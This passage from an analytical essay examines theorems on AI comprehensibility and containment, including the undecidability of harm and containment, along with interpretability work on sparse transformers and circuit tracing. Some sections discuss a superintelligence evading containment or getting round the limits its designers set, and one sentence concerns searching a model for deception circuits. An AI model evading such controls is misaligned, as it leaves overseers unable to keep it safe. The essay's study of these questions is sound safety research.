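Weather forecasters use "calibrated" in a weaker sense. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, though she can be badly wrong about a particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan's A has to be within 25 percentage points on every program, including one written to defeat it. Their result does not rule out a system that is calibrated in the forecaster's sense and as good as people at judging ordinary software.

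The theorem also does not limit current language models. They make false claims, so they are not accurate by this definition, and they could in principle match people on every problem. The trade-off resembles Turing's remark that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent. Mathematicians already divide the work this way, using fallible language models to find proofs and Lean's kernel to check them. This combination produced the Yang–Mills proof, though it still fails on some program like G.

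### Understanding a program well enough to beat it

The person in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof doesn't need to understand A, but Arthur Charlesworth, of the University of Richmond in Virginia, studied what follows when someone understands a program very well. He published his *Comprehensibility Theorem* in a logic journal in 2006 and explained it for AI researchers in the 2014 article. The theorem concerns an *agent* (a person, a robot or a group) and software, S, that tries to solve halting problems. If the agent can correctly deduce certain facts about when S is right and wrong, it can also correctly deduce that S lacks the agent's own ability to solve halting problems.

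Charlesworth explains the idea with a game. Two players receive the text of a program, and each answers "halts" or "does not halt", or gives no answer. A player can win by being right when the other is wrong. A player can also win by giving the right answer, proving it, and proving that the other will not give it. The agent beats S with a program called CheckMate, which works much like Turing's contrary program and begins by running S on CheckMate's own text:

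- If S answers "halts", CheckMate goes into an endless loop.
- If S answers "does not halt", CheckMate stops.
- If S never answers, CheckMate waits for ever.

In each of the three cases, S fails to give the right answer. An agent that understands S well enough knows which case applies, and so knows the right answer.

Suppose, for example, that S runs any program for a thousand steps, answers "halts" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise gives no answer. When S runs CheckMate, CheckMate is still running its own copy of S after a thousand steps, so S gives no answer and CheckMate waits for ever. Anyone who has followed this can answer "does not halt" and prove that S will not give that answer.

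The proof does not assume that even 1 per cent of S's answers are right, and the agent can make any number of mistakes about other things as long as it is right about S. Earlier attempts to apply Gödel's work to minds assumed a reasoner that never contradicts itself, but people do contradict themselves. Even careful mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map had a flaw that Percy Heawood pointed out only eleven years later.

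Charlesworth also had to avoid paradoxes like the one raised by the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true." If the sentence were false, some human could correctly prove it, which would make it true. So it must be true. But this reasoning looks like a correct proof by a human, which would make the sentence false. Informal arguments about what people can prove about their own abilities risk the same kind of paradox, so Charlesworth models the agent's proofs as formal ones, in a system that extends ordinary arithmetic and has exact rules for what counts as a proof.

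### How much the agent has to deduce

To understand S in Charlesworth's sense, the agent must be able to prove, for every program, whether S would give a wrong answer about it. If S gives an answer, the agent must also be able to prove what that answer is, where the formal system allows such a proof. The agent must also be able to prove that S's outputs are answers to halting problems, and to draw a few simple conclusions from all this.

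This standard is very strict. Suppose S answers "halts" every time. S is easy to understand completely, but knowing that it is wrong about the Fermat program requires knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. An agent that could establish for every program whether S is wrong would have to solve every halting problem, which no agent can do by following a fixed procedure. Someone can therefore understand completely how a one-line program works, predict its every output, and still not comprehend it in this sense. The thousand-step version is easier to comprehend because it is never wrong. Charlesworth notes that the requirement could be much weaker, and his proof applies it only to the program built from S.

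The theorem also implies that if some software matches its designers' ability to solve halting problems, they cannot deduce all these facts about it. Among the proved results, this comes closest to the claim that people cannot understand a machine as intelligent as themselves. But S lacks the agent's ability if it fails on even one halting problem that the agent can solve. Deep Blue doesn't attempt halting problems, so its designers would have beaten it easily at Charlesworth's game, CheckMate, though not at chess. A designer could therefore comprehend a program in Charlesworth's strict sense even if it were better than she is at everything except CheckMate.

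The agent can also be a team that includes computers, as long as the theorem's conclusion is about that same team. The whole team, with its tools, might be able to comprehend a program that no single member can. Charlesworth states that his theorem does not show that human-level AI is impossible.

### What Knuth's thesis adds

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Charlesworth derives from this a claim he calls *Knuth's Thesis*, that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He takes no position on whether it is true.

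If it is, no agent can fully understand itself. Suppose a mathematician tries to. If no program could accurately simulate her, the thesis rules out full understanding. If some program could, and she could deduce Charlesworth's facts about it, she could also deduce that it lacks her ability to solve halting problems. But an accurate simulation would have exactly her ability, so she cannot deduce those facts. A team of colleagues might still comprehend the simulation if together they could solve a halting problem that she could not.

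The thesis uses "fully" in a very demanding sense. A cardiologist understands why a heart pumps blood, though she could prove very little about a program that simulated every cell in it. Charlesworth suggests that some form of self-comprehension may be essential for the reflection that leads to self-improvement. If so, a form weaker than full comprehension must often be enough. For example, a runner who notices that she always starts too fast can correct it without a theory of her whole mind.

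### Deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program and input, one can write a second program that runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program harms people only if the original stops. A procedure that always recognised harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

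They also argue that no one can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. A containment procedure would block the machine whenever its program was going to harm people and let it run otherwise. They assume that such a machine could run any program and could act harmfully. Under these assumptions, no single procedure can decide correctly in every case. They write that people can hope at best for an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

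Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with the example of a pocket calculator. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, because someone could write a program that behaves like one only if some other program stops. Engineers can still make reliable calculators because they choose which program to write. Following Jaime Sevilla and John Burden, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the theorem can apply only to AI systems whose harmful behaviour depends on running arbitrary programs.

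The errors can also be limited to blocking harmless programs. A guard could block every program that it hadn't proved harmless within an hour. It would block many harmless programs, but it would never allow a harmful one, as long as its definition of harm and its model of the world were right. The theorem rules out only a guard that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one.

A time limit also changes the problem. If a program has to finish within a day, a checker can run it in isolation for a day to see whether it does. Panigrahy and Sharan's construction with the trillion steps implies that an accurate checker sometimes can't find out much faster.

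Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a fully general programming language. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also find it plausible that highly intelligent systems can run any program, and say it is up to engineers to show how to build ones whose safety does not depend on this.

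A machine that can run any program cannot necessarily take every action. For example, a counter in a drug pump can keep the dose below a limit whatever the pump's AI program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use their phones with confidence even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable because a very capable machine might find a way around a limit that its designers thought secure, but the halting problem does not show whether it could.

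### Fox's correction

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result. In their account, if some programs have a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on which output a program gives for each input. It does not cover whether a program has more than a hundred lines, for example, which anyone can decide by counting them. Intelligence may depend partly on how a machine reaches its outputs, in which case the theorem does not settle whether a procedure could recognise it. Fox suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had needed a year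 to answer each question, although its answers would have been the same.

Fox makes the same point about containment. A machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Anyone who could watch the memory would learn the secret, so whether the machine is contained depends on more than its answers. Fox proves that some properties that depend on a machine's inner workings are also undecidable, and he suspects that containment may be one of them. He does not show that people can recognise intelligence or containment, and he agrees that containment is undecidable if only the outputs count. His correction therefore affects the claim about recognising intelligence more than the proof about harm, which does not need Rice's theorem.

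Designers can avoid the halting problem by restricting the programming language. If a language has only loops that repeat a number of times fixed before they start, and no procedures that call themselves, every program written in it stops. A simple checker can confirm from a program's text that it follows these rules, without predicting any of its outputs. The restrictions do prevent programmers from writing some programs that they could have written in a less restricted language.

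### Finite minds and exact explanations

Yampolskiy gives a short proof that people cannot predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent. He concludes from this that AI can never be completely safe. That conclusion doesn't follow from unpredictability alone, because a machine that can only choose among harmless actions is safe even if nobody knows which it will choose. It also requires that the machine can do harm and that people cannot prevent this by limiting what the machine can do.

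Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives another argument, based on the size of minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some of the infinitely many possible minds have far more. A person cannot match each state of such a mind with a different state of her own, so she can never fully understand it.

But people can understand a thing without having a separate mental state for each of its states. Someone who has learnt to add in columns knows how to add numbers of any length, of which there are infinitely many. By the estimate that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite, a brain stores at most about 10¹⁵ bits. Six 30-terabyte hard disks store more than that, and so have more possible states than the brain, yet engineers understand how they work. The argument still applies to a machine so irregular that no rule describes it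 more briefly than a complete list of its states. The number of states does not show whether a very intelligent machine would have to be that irregular.

Yampolskiy uses a similar count to argue that no explanation of certain decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines an AI system that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that includes all hundred facts and every weight in the system's neural network would be useless to the applicant. One that mentions only the two most important facts would leave out 98 others that also affected the result.

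He argues that an explanation generally has to be shorter than the full model without losing anything relevant, and that some data cannot be shortened without loss. For instance, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code.

The counting argument proves that some strings cannot be shortened, but it does not prove that a trained network's decisions are among them. Training fits a network to data that usually contain many regularities, so the result may be far from random. The mortgage applicant may also not need the whole calculation explained. "You would have been approved if your debts had been £5,000 lower" is short, and the lender can check that it is exactly true by rerunning the system with the lower figure. This explanation leaves out much of the calculation but tells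 her what she could change.

Yampolskiy also cites Charlesworth's theorem and concludes that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. This conclusion goes further than the theorem. An agent that cannot prove everything Charlesworth requires about a simulation of itself may still be able to explain a particular decision, just as a chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that checkmate follows in twelve moves.

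### Predicting one's own decisions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the halting problem doesn't prevent people from making particular AI systems safe. They offer a different argument, which is meant to apply to any single system that is intelligent enough:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a procedure could predict with certainty that a sufficiently intelligent system will be safe, the system could use that procedure to predict the result of its own deliberation.
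3. Therefore no such procedure exists.

They support the first premise by intuition rather than proof. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and they think no one can know the outcome for certain without weighing them. This resembles computational irreducibility, applied to thought. They do not deny that deliberation follows natural laws. An outsider with enough knowledge of a woman's brain might predict whether she will choose pasta or ratatouille, but the calculation would take her far longer than deciding.

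For the second premise, they argue that a useful safety predictor has to be simpler than the system it judges, and that a very intelligent system can use any procedure that is sufficiently simpler than itself. They see three possible ways around this problem. Developers might settle for probable safety. They might build a system that cannot apply the predictor to itself, perhaps because it does not know its own program. Or they might use a predictor that is more complex than the system but not intelligent, and therefore does not need a predictor of its own. They doubt that any of these is promising.

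The link between safety and deliberation is also a problem, because a system can sometimes predict that it will act safely without predicting what it will decide. Suppose an AI system buys office supplies with a card that the bank declines for purchases above £100. The system may not know what it will buy, but it can predict with certainty that no purchase will cost more than £100. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a more intelligent system might deliberate about how to get round the limit. Their argument is therefore stronger where safety depends on what the system decides than where it depends on limits the system cannot change.

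They also concede that the argument does not rule out probable predictions. A man can be fairly confident, without thinking about it in detail, that he will not have ice cream for dinner. But they think the stakes are too high for plausible predictions, and that developers would need provable error margins. They doubt that this is possible, partly because of the *good regulator theorem* of 1970. They take it to mean that any controller of a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as the system. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and perhaps as dangerous.

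If the theorem is read that strongly, it would also rule out thermostats, which keep a room at 20 degrees while representing only its temperature. How much of a system a controller has to represent depends on what it has to control. A guard that had to prevent every possible harm might need a very detailed model of an AI system, but the bank needs only the price of the purchase.

### Which premises the results support

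The argument from foresight began with the premise that reliable engineering uses parts whose behaviour engineers can foresee. Turing's theorem and the proof about harm give engineers a good reason to write programs whose behaviour they can work out, because no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The theorems do not show that such programs must be weak, and Deep Blue is evidence that they need not be. The argument's next premise only defines deliberate design, so no theorem could prove or refute it.

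Charlesworth, Yampolskiy, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lend some support to the further premise that people could not understand a machine more intelligent than themselves. But each sets a standard for understanding that people rarely meet even for simple machines. Charlesworth requires a proof about every program, Yampolskiy requires an account of every state, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require certainty about the outcome of deliberation. A designer who needs to know only that a machine will stay within certain limits could know enough without coming close to meeting any of these standards.

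None of the results supports the premise that designers can foresee only what they comprehend. Like Wolfram's automata, several of them show that comprehension does not guarantee foresight, since people can understand every line of a program and still be unable to foresee whether it will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan's proof provides a counterexample to the premise. A could be a neural network with billions of weights that nobody can read, and a person who rightly trusts it would still know that G stops on every input. She needs only a good reason to believe that A's verdicts are never false, even if she doesn't know why A reaches them. For a large network, she would have to find that reason in its record on past cases or in what researchers can discover about its internal parts.

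## How far people can understand capable systems, and what it costs

How much researchers can discover about a network's internal parts depends partly on how long a theory of intelligence has to be. It might fit on a few pages, like the laws of electricity, in which case people could learn it and use it to design capable machines deliberately. Or it might be as long and shapeless as a telephone directory, and even very clever people would have to learn it one entry at a time.

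### Simple principles or a pile of tricks

The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming first. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools for separate problems. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) tried to work out which view was closer to the truth.

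They thought that if efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, human-level AI would probably arrive through a breakthrough and without much warning. People might also be able to design machines far above the human level that were transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate tricks, they expected gradual progress with black-box techniques, and machines too complicated to prove safe.

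Some of their evidence is mathematical. *Solomonoff induction* can learn to predict any sequence that a program could produce, and it fits in 100 lines of Python. It considers every program whose output begins with the data so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, so it predicts 0 next. A 20-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives 0 a probability of about 0.999. If the next digit is 1, the method discards the shorter program.

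With enough data, this method predicts at least as well as any computable predictor. But it needs infinite computing power, because it must run infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. A related method finds a nearly optimal program for any well-defined problem, but takes too long to be useful in practice. Salamon and colleagues accept that these results leave open whether an equally general method could run on a real computer, and whether it would be simple.

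The *no-free-lunch theorems* limit how general a learner can be. Suppose a learner has seen the binary digits 000 and has to guess the fourth. If all sixteen strings of four binary digits are equally likely, 0001 is as likely as 0000, so always guessing 0 works no better than always guessing 1. One learner can do better than another only if the world has regularities that suit it. Salamon and colleagues infer that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity. The theorems are therefore compatible with a short theory of intelligence, but part of that theory would have to be about the world.

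Biology also provides evidence about whether intelligence has simple principles. If it does, evolution could produce a cleverer animal by adding more copies of brain structures it already had, much as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding more of the same circuits. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate tricks, no simple mutation would help much, because the existing tricks would be little help in producing new ones. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it cannot be very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. But people find long mental arithmetic much harder than recognising a face, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones.

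Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles, and they called it extremely preliminary.

Since 2010, developers have used gradient descent to train networks for text, images, protein structures and board games. A person can work through the procedure by hand for a simple example such as a pan of water, and no one had to invent a separate technique for each ability. This is better evidence for a general method of learning than anything available in 2010.

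The tricks may only have moved into the weights, though. Gradient descent could have collected thousands of special cases from the data and stored them there, where they are hard to see. This would fit Patel and Han's estimate that better data contributed more than better recipes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to living things, which are extremely intricate even though the basic principles of evolution are simple.

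The 2010 forecasts have come true in a combination that Salamon and colleagues did not describe. The learning method is simple, but progress has come through black boxes. Their single scale of intelligibility did not separate understanding the learning method from understanding the mechanism it produces.

### Understandable in principle

In *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably." A longer companion piece, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, gives their reasons. Many scientists once wrongly believed that chemistry and physics could never explain life. The human brain evolved to make things like hand axes, and much the same brain later designed nuclear reactors without growing a special region for them. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, so some stable calculation must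 be going on in their heads. Researchers have also made progress already. For example, Solomonoff's weights define exactly what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another.

The argument from hand axes is probably the best of these, because it concerns one mechanism that serves many purposes. The repeated joke is weaker evidence, because repetition shows that there is a definite mechanism but not how long a description of it would be. A telephone directory gives the same number every time someone looks up a name, but no short theory will generate its contents.

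Yudkowsky and Soares write that a short, complete description of ChatGPT may not exist, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. They compare this to a burning log. Chemists know what fire is and why it happens, but nobody can predict which bit of wood will become the first ember to float away. Similarly, a mature science of intelligence might explain how to build a capable machine without explaining any particular network trained before that science existed.

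If they are right, missing knowledge, rather than a permanent feature of the human mind, stops people from deliberately designing such a machine today. They add that humanity is nowhere near having this knowledge.

### A language model with most of its connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make networks easier to understand by changing how they trained them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, almost none of the weights are zero, so each unit is connected to many others, and it may respond to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, which left only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models.

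They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest *circuit*, the smallest set of internal parts that could still do the task with all other parts frozen at their average values. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

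The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another indicates which type it is, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. An *attention head*, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the detector to find the opening mark and then copies its type to the end of the string. A person who follows these steps can understand why the model closes the string correctly.

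Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Two are needed when the list is inside another list. The circuit detects this by averaging the open brackets over all the tokens so far, rather than counting them. Suppose it treats a list as nested when this average is above 0.08. If there are two open brackets among 20 tokens, the average is 0.1 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. But if the same two are among 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model incorrectly writes only one.

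Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and the prediction was correct. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Although nobody had designed the circuit, understanding it let the researchers foresee a mistake, as deliberate design requires.

### The price of a readable model

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. If the computing for a dense model cost £1 million, it would cost £100 million to £1 billion for an equally capable sparse one.

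A company with a fixed budget would get a less capable model if it insisted on a readable one. If the 2020 scaling law applied, getting 100 times less out of the same computing would raise the loss by about 26 per cent, since 100^0.05 is about 1.26. A factor of 1,000 would raise it by about 41 per cent. Patel and Han's estimates of the gains from better data and training recipes multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years. At that rate, developers would need about seven years to make up for a factor of 100, and about eleven for a factor of 1,000. These conversions are rough, because Gao and colleagues measured the inefficiency only on small models, but they suggest how far a company could fall behind rivals that did not insist on readable models. Conjecture had expected cognitive emulation to be slower than opaque training, but did not have such figures.

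Many units in the sparse models stopped doing anything during training, which wasted computing that better methods might save. Making a model sparser made it easier to read but less capable, whereas making it larger with the same number of non-zero weights improved both readability and capability. So far, Gao and colleagues have found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, less than a thousandth of the number in GPT-3. They doubt that sparse networks will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They hope instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and then look for the same patterns in more capable networks.

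Reading a sparse model also takes time. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of researcher time on each of three circuits, picked for their apparent simplicity. Automation could help. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automatic procedure found understandable descriptions for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, a much larger share than in dense ones.

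### A readable circuit can be the wrong one

A circuit can be easy to understand and still misdescribe how the model works. Drori (2026) reproduced the main results with simple English sentences in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, then gave the search program a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when Leo ran", the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Ordinary English gives a model no reason to learn this rule, but the program still found about 30 parts that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. It needed about ten parts for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she".

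This can happen because many contributions inside a network partly cancel out. For example, 7 − 6 + 4 − 3 = 2, but deleting the negative terms gives 11, and deleting the positive terms gives −9. A program that can switch off thousands of parts of a network has far more options, so it may produce a computation that the full network never performs.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her" or "him". In the examples the program used to find circuits, the two names always belonged to people of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by picking the opposite of the second. When both people were of the same sex, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second name. Yet many of the circuits got nearly all of these sentences wrong, and a researcher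 who had studied only one of those circuits would have predicted the opposite of what the model usually does.

Drori blames the search for circuits rather than sparse training. The bracket circuit looks more trustworthy because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake and then observed that mistake in the full model, which is a stronger test than getting the right answers in the cases used to find the circuit.

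### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

Because readable models are so expensive, researchers at Anthropic tried to read a dense model the company already sold, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate part of the original. The second network's units are called *features*. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, but only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme. A program can then graph the features that led to the answer for any prompt.

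Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the representation of Texas in the original model and put in the one for California. The model answered "Sacramento". When the model had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the line's final word, "rabbit", were active before it had written the first word.

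These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The best replacement for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original in half of the cases, on prompts selected to exclude the easiest. The method also cannot explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. A graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections after a program has removed its less important parts. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

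The replacement can also mislead researchers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines the type of replacement that Ameisen and colleagues used. In a small logical network with a known mechanism, the replacement turned chains of several steps into direct, one-step links that gave the same answers. Imagine a burglar alarm in which an open door turns on an "intruder" signal, and that signal turns on the siren. A diagram with a wire straight from the door to the siren would correctly predict when the siren sounds, but a technician who relied on it would not know that cutting the intruder signal would silence the alarm.

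Training the replacement encourages this, because it favours explanations with few active features and lets an early feature affect all the later layers directly. A LessWrong post on the same work, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presents evidence that this also happens in real language models. The Sacramento experiment offers some protection against this error, because changing the middle step changed the original model's answer. Researchers may also not need the replacement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's ordinary neurons can describe its computations about as sparsely as one common kind of learned feature, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly.

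### From one circuit to a whole model

Researchers who have explained one circuit may still know little about what the same parts do elsewhere. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the other 32 may matter for tasks unrelated to quotation marks. Commenting on Gao's announcement of the results, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach could scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

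The amount of work is also a problem. If a model had a million distinct behaviours and each took a researcher one day to explain, a thousand researchers working 250 days a year would need four years. By then the model would be out of date.

Researchers could instead explain a random sample of the million behaviours. If all 300 behaviours in a sample were harmless, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred of the million were harmful (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). But that could still leave nearly 10,000 harmful ones. The circuits published so far are not a random sample either, because researchers chose them for their simplicity or because the method had worked on them.

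Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that partial understanding can create false confidence. If researchers find no circuit for deception in a readable replacement for a model, they can conclude only that they did not find one there. The original model may work differently even if it gives the same answers. Finding a harmful circuit is much more informative if changing it in the original model then stops the harmful behaviour. Interpretability is therefore better at present for investigating a suspicion than for declaring a model safe. Barez and colleagues also write that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer.

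A safety team needs to know which of a model's million behaviours deserve attention, and it will probably have to use AI to find them. It does not need to comprehend the model in Charlesworth's strict sense.

### AI systems that do the interpreting

AI systems already do some of this work. In the study of individual weights, which also appeared at a conference as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a language model wrote the descriptions. Other researchers have built agents that form a hypothesis about a network, choose a tool to test it, run the experiment and revise the hypothesis. For example, an agent testing whether a model is hiding a gender bias could look for information about gender in the model's internal activity, alter that information and see whether the model's answers change.

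Barez and colleagues report a comparison in which current tools for reading a model's internal activity gave AI agents no clear advantage over asking the model questions and observing its answers. This suggests that, for now, AI agents that interpret models are mostly extending the kind of testing developers already do, though better tools could change this.

People can check an AI system's explanation without being able to find it themselves. Suppose an agent reports that a unit in a neural network detects the names of rivers. A researcher can collect a thousand new sentences, use the description to predict where the unit will be active, and compare her predictions with its actual activity. This resembles checking a formal proof, except that a high score does not guarantee that the description is right about the next sentence. If she had a million such descriptions, she could test a random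 sample and find that most are accurate. She would then have a reliable reference work about the network, but she would still need to know what to look up.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learnt

People can also try to learn from a more capable machine instead of taking it apart. AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not yet have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

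To find a concept, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play in a position with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a combination of the network's internal numbers that was consistently higher, or consistently lower, along the preferred line. If such a combination recurred in other positions with similar plans, it might represent an idea behind those plans.

Most of the candidate concepts were unsuitable because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions in which the concept mattered. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts did not seem specific to AlphaZero's games. About 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates were left.

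Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
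| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues named the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but didn't reveal who had which score. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two.

The study had only four players, so it is a proof of concept. Studying the solutions may also have prompted them to look for stranger moves in general, although players at this level do that anyway. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on equally hard puzzles unrelated to the concepts. The experiment with the weaker version of AlphaZero did have a comparison, and the network learned considerably more from concept positions than from random ones. After only 50 passes through a small set of examples,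 it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This seems only to lose time for White. In one continuation, however, the pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king so much that a queen sacrifice works for White. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept went from none out of four to two out of four.

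The grandmasters received no names or explanations for the concepts, and Schut and colleagues had trouble putting some of them into words. The players gained a partial understanding of AlphaZero's behaviour but learnt nothing about the network's mechanism. Even after studying, they missed more than half of its moves. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero can choose complicated positions because it calculates so much, a capacity that no lesson can give a person.

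According to the reconstructed argument, designers can deliberately build only what they comprehend. If these results hold up, a machine that already exceeds their comprehension can help to extend it. Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because the students were among the best in the world and AlphaZero could supply a reliable answer to every puzzle. In a field where nobody can tell whether the machine is right, students could learn its mistakes as easily as its insights.

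## Whether understanding carries over from one level to the next

Developers who raise AI capability one level at a time rarely have a test of whether a new system is safe that is as direct as playing out AlphaZero's advice on a chessboard. They have to judge the system using their own abilities and the systems they already trust. If they approve it, it helps them judge the next one. Every proposal to advance in stages depends on people being able to keep making these judgments.

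Some understanding carries over to the next level without further work. If developers train the new model by gradient descent, as they did the old one, they understand the method as well as before. What they know about the old model's behaviour is a less reliable guide to the new one, as GPT-4's unexpected success at Hindsight Neglect showed. A diagram of a circuit in one network describes another network only if training has produced the same circuit again. Developers therefore need a way to evaluate each new system that doesn't assume it resembles the last one.

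### Iterated amplification

One way is to make the system being trained part of the judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called this *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and gave the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person working alone could only guess which is better, and would have to wait perhaps ten years to see the results. Instead, she splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs more, which serves more people and what could go wrong with each. She gives each one to a separate copy of an AI system and combines the answers.

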